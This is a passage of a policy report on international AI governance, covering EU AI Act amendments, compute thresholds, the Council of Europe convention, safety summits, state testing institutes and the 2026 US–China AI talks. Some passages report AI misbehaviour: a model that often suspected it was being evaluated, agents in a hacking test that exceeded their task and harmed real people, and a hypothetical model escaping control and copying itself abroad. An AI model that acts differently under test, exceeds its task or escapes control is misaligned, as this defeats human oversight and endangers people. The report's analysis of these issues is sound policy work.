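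The EU changed the Act's deadlines after it took effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, which would postpone the high-risk rules by more than a year (Euronews, 2025). The part on AI became law on 27 July 2026, a few days before most of those rules were due to apply. The new dates in the table come from SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, except those for the new bans, which come from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

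| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as employment, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

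The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also give a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The delay came partly because companies were still waiting for the technical standards and guidelines that would tell them how to comply, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. Politics probably contributed too. The Commission presented the package as reducing burdens on business, and Leicht thinks American hostility to the Act has held it back somewhat.

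The EU amended the AI Act in only eight months, much faster than most treaties allow. Governments used the amendment to postpone duties as well as to add new bans, so making an AI treaty easy to update would also make it easy to weaken.

### How a fixed compute threshold ages

The Act's rules on the most powerful models depend partly on a compute threshold. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Negotiators chose that number in 2023, when only a few models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, were thought to exceed it.

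That number ages as training methods improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After t years, what once took 10^25 operations takes

10^25 / 3^t

Three years have now passed since the December 2023 deal. By this calculation, a developer could train a model as capable as the ones the negotiators had in mind with about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 4% of the threshold. A little over four years after the deal, the figure falls below 10^23, the level the Commission's guidelines use to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

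The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If the computation needed fell by only half each year, it would be 1.25 × 10^24 after three years, and if it fell fivefold, it would be 8 × 10^22. In every case it is well below the threshold.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that fall below the EU's threshold as near the frontier in 2025. It puts the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24.

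Scher and colleagues' own draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations, but that limit too would become less effective as training methods improved. If efficiency tripled each year, a model trained at the limit three years from now would match one trained today with 2.7 × 10^25 operations. The treaty would let the parties change the limit, and would also restrict research into better training methods. Those restrictions would keep the limit effective for longer, but they are much more intrusive than counting chips.

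The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation it issues under powers the Act gives it. The Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, which either can extend by another three. A majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments can block the change. If neither objects, the new figure applies across the EU without a vote in any national parliament.

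The procedure takes about six months, compared with a year for an adjustment to the ozone limits. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of 3) in six months. The procedure is therefore fast enough to keep the threshold roughly up to date if the Commission starts it in time.

A harder problem is deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold. It has to fall if the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, and it will then cover more and more small developers. It has to rise if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, because the largest developers use more computation each year. If that amount grows fourfold annually, a threshold that followed the frontier would reach 6.4 × 10^26 after three years, about 1,700 times the threshold that would hold capability constant. Diplomats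 would have to agree on the aim before agreeing on an adjustment procedure, and a country with many small developers would probably prefer the higher threshold.

The Act relies less on its threshold because it lets the Commission use judgement. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria such as test results and the number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. It is easier to give this discretion to a regulator that all parties already accept than to a new international body whose judgement rivals might distrust.

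### Who negotiated the convention

The Council of Europe took up AI in May 2019, when its members' ministers called for a study of a possible legal framework. In its December 2020 study, the preparatory committee put forward a framework convention, like the one that began the ozone treaties. The committee saw advantages in this form because detailed duties might be premature, states would accept general ones more readily, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation (Stoyanova, 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

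A new committee began negotiating the convention in 2022. All 46 Council of Europe members could vote, while the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part without a vote. China, India and Russia were absent. Hoxtell (2025) gives the fullest account of the talks in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*. Hoxtell interviewed seven people, most of them participants, and found that the United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's 27 members, dominated.

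According to Hoxtell, Commission officials also deliberately slowed the talks in 2022, while the EU was still working on the AI Act, because they did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. EU governments gave the Commission a mandate that November, but serious bargaining began only in spring 2023 and finished a year later. The process took five years from the ministers' request to adoption, but most of that time was spent on studies and on waiting for the EU to settle its own position.

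ChatGPT seems to have disrupted these talks less than it disrupted the Act. The main disputes were about which organisations the treaty should cover, and new models did little to change the answers. The negotiators had also defined AI broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, so they did not need a new category for chatbots.

### What negotiators gave up for an American signature

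The convention drafts of 2022 and early 2023 covered AI activities by public and private organisations. They also gave individuals specific rights, such as access to records and human review of decisions. Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights had disappeared by July 2023.

US negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors, because Congress had not passed a broader AI law. Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom backed them. In early 2024, all five countries were threatening not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. It is less clear who wanted to remove the individual rights, because the Council of Europe keeps governments' negotiating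 positions secret.

The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state exempted them. The final text (Council of Europe, 2024) instead requires each party to "address risks and impacts" from private companies' use of AI, either by applying the treaty's rules to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary schemes. Each party must declare its choice. Norway said it would apply the treaty's rules to companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) unanimously called the arrangement "a significant loophole".

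The EU was also responsible for a gap in the treaty. The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on how their security services use AI. The EU refused because its members guard their control over security policy. The final text excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security.

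Campaign groups could attend the plenary meetings but not the drafting sessions. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, says that governments excluded them at the request of the United States. Hoxtell says that the United Kingdom and some EU members also wanted confidential drafting, and that the Commission, which had favoured openness, gave way.

The United States signed on 5 September 2024, the first day it could, but Hoxtell thinks it is highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump. Trump has also revoked the executive order on AI that had shaped the American position in the talks. So the other governments weakened the treaty for a partner that will probably stay outside it. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also signed, though, and might not have accepted a stronger text.

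This episode supports Leicht's general point, though American interests changed later than he predicts. They stayed fairly stable during the talks and shifted when the presidency changed hands, between signature and ratification.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

Albania became the 21st signatory to the convention in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, 20 months after signing, following a European Parliament vote of 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed no other ratification, and the treaty was not in force.

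For the convention to enter into force, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's decision to join as a bloc has made this harder. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three. None of its 27 members has signed separately, so the three must come from the 15 Council of Europe members outside the EU that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

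If four signatories, including three of those 15, ratified in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027, more than seven and a half years after the preparatory committee began. By then, at their recent pace, each of the two main American developers would have replaced its best model about twelve times since the convention opened for signature.

The delay also keeps other countries out. Until the treaty is in force, only the EU, Council of Europe members and states that took part in the talks can join. Afterwards, other states can join only if every party agrees to invite them. Brazil, Chile, Ghana and South Korea have shown interest in observing the Council of Europe's work on AI, according to Hoxtell, but they cannot yet join the treaty.

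### Durable or empty

The convention's principles include human dignity, transparency, accountability and reliability, and none of them depends on how a model works. Hoxtell considers this a strength and compares the convention to the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, which is still in use because its drafters did not tie it to particular technologies. A government that uses AI to decide on welfare claims would have the same duties whatever model it bought.

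Some of those duties are fairly concrete. Each party must assess the effects of AI on human rights, give people who suffer serious harm to their rights a way to complain, and set up an independent body to oversee compliance. It must also report to the other parties within two years of joining. These duties could require real changes in a country without an AI law, but EU members must already do most of what they require under the AI Act.

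The convention requires much less of frontier developers. It does not apply to research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. This exemption probably covers most of what a company does with a new model before release. After release, a state can choose voluntary measures for companies. The convention is durable on frontier AI largely because it requires so little, with no limits on training or capabilities that new models could make obsolete.

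Strengthening the Council of Europe convention would be slow. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a single party could block a change indefinitely. The parties could write an additional treaty instead, but it would need its own negotiation and would bind only the states that joined it. In the meantime, officials can revise the practical guidance. In November 2024 the negotiating committee published HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

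Stoyanova argues that the treaty's general wording does not necessarily make its duties weak. The treaty requires AI activities to be consistent with human rights law, so courts can use that law to decide what a vague principle requires. She also expects the principles to help judges develop human rights standards for AI. This is plausible in Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights often draws on other treaties when it interprets its own. It would help people much less in the United States, Canada or Japan, which are outside that court's jurisdiction. Even in Europe, a case can take years to reach a judgment.

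## AI summits, safety institutes and the UN scientific panel

The Council of Europe convention took five years to write and does not yet bind anyone. Governments have had results within months from AI summits, state institutes that test new models, and panels of scientists who report on the evidence, because no parliament has to ratify what these produce. Middle powers have done much of this work, but it depends on cooperation that the leading companies and states can withdraw.

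### The summits

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on the safety of advanced AI. Less than five months later, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to build a shared understanding of the risks.

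| Summit | Hosts | Announced | Held | Main result | Who declined to sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | June 2023 | 1–2 November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Neither the US nor China |
| Seoul | South Korea and United Kingdom | November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | Safety commitments by 16 companies, ministerial statement by 27 countries and the EU | China (ministerial statement) |
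| Paris | France and India | November 2023 | 10–11 February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI by about 60 signatories | United States and United Kingdom |
| New Delhi | India | February 2025 | 16–21 February 2026 | Declaration by 89 countries and the EU | Neither the US nor China |
| Geneva | Switzerland | Dates announced July 2026 | 21–22 June 2027 | | |

The British government said the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and dealt too little with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech in Paris.

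India won back both countries with an undemanding text. A revised draft went to EU governments on 10 February 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), and the signatories endorsed the declaration eleven days later. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that it contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities, and counted 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) put the total at 89 countries and the EU.

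Governments can evidently agree on a declaration within months, but the summits are getting further apart. Seoul came six and a half months after Bletchley, Paris nearly nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the date of the Geneva summit in July. That summit will take place 16 months after New Delhi. If the two main American developers keep up their recent pace, each will replace its best model about six times between New Delhi and Geneva.

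### Did companies keep their Seoul commitments?

Companies made the most specific promises of the summit series. At Seoul, 16 developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining what level of severe risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Four more companies joined later.

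Most of the leading American developers published a framework. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR found that 12 of the 20 signatories had done so. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among those that had not. xAI, one of the 12, had published only a draft. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

Companies were also supposed to be open about their models' capabilities and risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish its first safety document on the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The three-week delay was short by diplomatic standards but took up more than a quarter of the typical interval between models.

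The promise to hold back a dangerous model is the most important one and the hardest to check. Each company sets its own limit and can change it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. The Seoul text has no procedure for deciding whether such a change breaks the commitment, and no penalty if it does. Companies have a fairly good record of publishing documents, but that record is little guide to whether any of them would give up a profitable model.

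### How a government institute tests a model

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about its first two years, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology.

A pre-release test begins when a developer gives the institute access to a nearly finished version of the model. Staff then measure what it can do and how easily a user can get past its safeguards. In one kind of study, novices or computer science students attempt parts of a harmful task with the model's help, and researchers measure how much it improves their results. The institute passes its findings to the developer, which can strengthen the safeguards. According to a UK government factsheet, the institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists. Some results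 stay secret because they could help an attacker.

The institute does not certify models as safe and cannot delay a release, so if it disagrees with a company about a model's danger, the company decides whether to release it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British AI policy.

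Testers also have very little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the access periods that developers and testers have disclosed. The institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its release in September 2025, tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days that November, and had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The list cannot establish a trend, because miclchen compiled it with an AI model and checked only some entries, and many developers disclose no figures.

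Still, all three periods are far shorter than the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models considers appropriate for most serious risks. Twenty working days is four weeks, more than a third of a 77-day release cycle, so allowing that much time would noticeably delay a developer. Apollo Research, a private British testing company, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

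A short test limits what anyone can conclude even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose testers run a scenario n times and the model never misbehaves. They can then be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about

3 / n

A model that completes 300 test runs without failing could still fail in nearly 1% of uses, or up to 10,000 times in a million. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

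The institute's recent work gives reason to doubt that assumption. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2 December 2026) uses the institute's tests of unreleased models to examine whether people can still supervise AI agents. A common method is to have one model read another's actions and written reasoning and stop it before it does harm. This works only if the reasoning is legible and honest, and if the monitored model does not behave better because it suspects a test. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This does not prove that the model changed its behaviour, but it makes good behaviour in the test less reassuring.

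The institute had warned in May 2026 that oversight was likely to erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the post, had shown through measurements that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Seven months from forecast to evidence is about as fast as public research gets, and no treaty body in the earlier cases worked that quickly on a subject that kept changing.

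Testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents with internet access had gone beyond their task during a hacking test and taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its most dangerous hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, and could resume most of its work only around the end of September.

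### Access depends on consent

At Bletchley, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. But by spring 2024 three of the four major developers had failed to give the UK institute the agreed access to their latest models, according to Politico reporting cited in Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Cooperation later improved, and in April 2026 the institute published an evaluation of how Claude Mythos Preview performed in simulated cyberattacks. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that most governments had no access to that model, and the EU received an offer of access only after talks with Anthropic.

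*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the American government was also dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September the White House asked both developers not to share new models with the British institute until US agencies had tested them. An official quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) said this was "because they’re American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

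The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the White House reversed its request in October. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. That is short for diplomacy but longer than any of the institute's three known testing periods with Claude models, so an interruption of that length can easily make the institute miss its only chance to examine a model before release.

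Withholding the models probably did not break the Seoul commitments. Under the commitments, companies should consider evaluations by independent testers, their home governments and other bodies those governments deem appropriate. Middle powers had therefore helped to write a text that let the United States decide whether they could take part in evaluating American companies' models.

The Commons committee wants British law to give the government a right of access to models. A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, so the government would no longer depend on developers' goodwill, but it would still need American consent. If the US government forbade an American company to share a model, the company would have to stay out of the British market or defy the order, and Britain could be left unable to use the model or test it.

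### The network of institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

The network's members compare testing methods and try to agree on good practice. They met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they finished their first guidance document (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The guidance appeared more than a year and a half after the network was founded, so even voluntary technical cooperation can fall behind when ten members have to agree.

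Software has spread faster than guidance. The British institute publishes Inspect, a free program for running tests on AI models. Several other national institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, already use it. An institute that writes the tools gains some influence over what everyone measures, without anyone having to sign an agreement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain build on this by helping to create an industry of certified testing companies. They also want the institute to develop ways of verifying claims about AI, since it belongs to neither AI superpower and could act as an honest broker. This work would resemble what the seismologists did before the test ban.

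China is not a member of the network. Chatham House notes that the members did not design the network for political action, but recommends that they use it to share information about threats and support rapid response teams. That seems feasible for members that already trust one another, but the September request showed that one member may restrict what another can see.

### Two scientific reports

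Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a report on the science of AI risk, now called the International AI Safety Report, from a group led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About a hundred experts worked on it, with advisers nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit within about six months, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025.

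The International AI Safety Report's yearly schedule soon proved too slow, since time horizons could grow about eightfold between editions. The report therefore added shorter updates in October and November 2025. The October update dealt largely with progress in models that reason step by step before answering, and the November update with technical safeguards. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

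The updates could appear quickly because governments did not have to approve each sentence, but this also means no government has to accept the findings. The report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies.

The UN's equivalent has a broader membership and took longer to set up. In September 2024 UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but they did not settle the rules for both until August 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes the resolution that did so. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over American opposition. They came from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel, which published a preliminary report in July 2026.

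The panel's reports must be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. In the first report, panel members warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a research institute that covers UN meetings. They presented it at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, which drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries. The Dialogue's four themes were opportunities, gaps between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. Its meetings will alternate between Geneva and New York.

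Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* gives the Dialogue's mandate as "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. Its main advantage is its broad membership, which lets countries outside the summits' inner circle and the network of institutes hear and question the same evidence as everyone else.

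UN members took 21 months to go from deciding to create a panel to receiving its first report, compared with six months for the group set up at Bletchley. They spent much of that time negotiating terms and finding panel members from every region. A government that distrusts Western experts has more reason to accept the UN panel's findings than the Bletchley group's, which could matter in later treaty talks. But at their recent pace, the two American developers would each have replaced their best model about eight times in those 21 months.

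### Whether keeping pace is enough

Middle powers have a case for concentrating on testing, standards and evidence, because these can change with the technology. An institute can write a new test in weeks, while the parties to a treaty may need years to amend it. A country can also employ good scientists without having an advanced AI company of its own, as Britain has shown.

Wilkinson and her colleagues at Chatham House counter that agencies rely on voluntary access or developers' own reports, and cannot force companies to disclose their training data or safety results. They add that Britain's initial commitment of £100 million over two years was less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. Britain's AI Security Institute accepts its lack of authority. Its staff wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that they were not seeking to mandate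 requirements for developers, though they hoped good practice would later inform formal standards.

Voluntary practices sometimes become law. In September 2025 California adopted a law requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, much as companies had promised in Seoul sixteen months earlier. The EU's code of practice also calls for such frameworks from developers of the most powerful models. The Seoul text was probably only one influence on these rules, since some companies had frameworks before the summit. But lawmakers could start from existing documents, much as earlier guidelines helped negotiators after Chernobyl.

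California and the EU could both impose those rules because companies are based there or want to sell there. Most middle powers have less bargaining power on their own. They can still influence regulation by developing tests that a stronger government or larger bloc later makes compulsory, but they don't control when that happens. Until then, if British testers found that a model was too dangerous to release, they could warn its developer and their own ministers, but the developer could still release it.

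The Commons committee is collecting evidence on whether Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global convention on AI safety. British negotiators could draw on existing test results and working methods, but they would still need the United States and China to agree to the limits.

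## The US–China talks of 2026 and the countries outside them

A global limit on AI would need the consent of the United States and China, and in 2026 the two governments began discussing AI again. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in just over six months. In September they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and on a dialogue about AI risks. In November the American side announced two further understandings, on "minimum guardrails" and on military uses. This was very fast by the standards of arms control, but the published text on AI is only a few sentences long, and other governments had no visible part in writing it.

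### How quickly the two governments moved

The first meeting took place in Beijing on 14 and 15 May and led to few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). China announced afterwards that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, but gave no date. The United States had made no similar announcement when the Washington think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

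In July Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's state visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first on AI under the Trump administration. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

The officials discussed AI during trade consultations on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, concentrated on creating an incident channel. Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and by the 26th both governments had announced the channel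 and the dialogue. After four months of waiting, they reached the agreement in about a week. The Moscow talks of 1963 took ten days, though they produced a treaty.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. This was 55 days after the Washington visit, less than the 77 days the main American developers typically take to replace their best model. A fourth meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

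### What each government announced

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 14–15 May | No AI dialogue announced at first | An AI dialogue, without a date |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for incidents |
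| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Minimum guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | More communication on safety risks, and AI always under human control |

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two September statements side by side. They are nearly identical, so officials evidently settled most of the wording together, though not the name of the technology. The White House said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout. The American term makes the dialogue sound more ambitious than it is, since neither statement deals specifically with systems that surpass human abilities.

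Neither government has explained which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what a warning should contain. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what the two sides would still have to decide: which events to report, how soon, what information to share, what happens if one side stays silent, and a common definition of a major risk. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September, so the governments planned to take up specific problems in November.

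These gaps matter because each government has reasons not to report. A warning that a developer had lost control of a model would embarrass the developer's country and might reveal how capable the model was. Without agreed criteria, each side will probably use the channel mainly for incidents that the other would notice anyway. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents was also vague about the threshold for reporting, but it did list what a warning must contain.

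Trump had played down the talks while they were under way. He said on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) contrasted his public rejection of guardrails with officials' private discussions. An incident channel suited both positions because it does not limit what either country's companies may build.

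Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, took a more favourable view in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). He thought working-level contacts and crisis procedures could stabilise relations better than personal diplomacy between two leaders. The governments had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. His argument is good, but it depends on officials actually meeting.

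### Whether the dialogue has met

On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

It is unclear whether the November session took place. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit, does not mention one. Five days later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the session as scheduled for November in a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). If the governments count the leaders' own conversation as the session, it cannot have gone into much detail. The meeting lasted an hour (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as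 trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026), and the two men also had tariffs, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan to discuss.

Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step but points out that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such requirements would be much harder to settle in a week, because they would impose duties on companies that both countries regard as national assets.

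### Guardrails and military decisions

After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails. He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that held the technology back. The Chinese account does not mention guardrails. Trump's position had moved noticeably in eight weeks, but he had not committed to anything that a later statement could contradict.

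Bessent announced the understanding on military AI the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in two different ways. In one version, people must take part in every military decision an AI system makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

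The difference is large. The first version would rule out a drone that finds and attacks a single truck without an operator, because the drone makes a military decision, while the second would allow it, because the attack is hardly a major operation. The second version would also change very little in practice, because commanders already decide whether to launch major operations. It goes further than the two countries' 2024 statement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but China's account of the summit includes nothing about military decisions. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

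On the day Bessent described this understanding, American diplomats in Geneva were still resisting a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible, because an oral understanding with one rival leaves the United States free to interpret it, while a protocol would give more than a hundred other governments a say in what it meant.

Competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chip restrictions may be harder to reconcile with the dialogue than he suggested, since China is unlikely to share much about its models with a government that is trying to slow their development.

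### What part other countries played

No middle power is publicly known to have drafted, hosted or mediated any of the 2026 agreements. The 2024 talks took place in Switzerland, but in 2026 the US and Chinese leaders met in each other's countries, and trade negotiators prepared the September agreement. APEC's members include Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, but the statements on guardrails and military AI came from a separate US–China meeting.

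According to 玉渊谭天, which interviewed participants in unofficial talks, some private third-party organisations travel between the two countries as go-betweens. It also spoke to Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought the state could build trust with China before the federal government was ready. Middle powers could fund or host such unofficial work.

Other countries mattered more as something to compete for. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). It also courts foreign governments with models that anyone can download. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was winning the AI race. The partnerships are very unlikely to have prompted the dialogue, which China had announced in May, two months before the Shanghai conference.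 Still, having two possible suppliers instead of one gives a country a little more room to bargain.

The incident channel could leave countries outside the talks worse informed than they would be after a nuclear accident. It connects only Washington and Beijing, but a model that escaped its developer's control could easily copy itself to servers in Sweden or Singapore. Third countries could ask to receive the same warnings. Sharing them would usually do the two powers little harm, though they would object where a warning revealed military secrets.

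玉渊谭天 calls for more countries to have a voice in AI discussions. China has reason to say this, since it would expect many developing countries to support it in a larger forum, but middle powers could still hold it to the offer.

### Does haste favour two governments?

The US–China agreement seems to show that two governments can act faster than a coalition. A simple model suggests that the number of governments matters less than whether all of them have to agree. Suppose each takes m weeks on average to accept a proposal, and that the waiting times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, in which most answers come fairly soon and a few come very late. If n governments take part and the text goes ahead once k of them have accepted, the expected wait is

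m × [1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)]

With an average of two weeks per government, the results are as follows.

| Negotiation | Expected wait for one round of answers |
|---|---|
| 2 governments, both needed | 3 weeks |
| 30 governments, all needed | 8 weeks |
| 30 governments, any 20 needed | 2.1 weeks |

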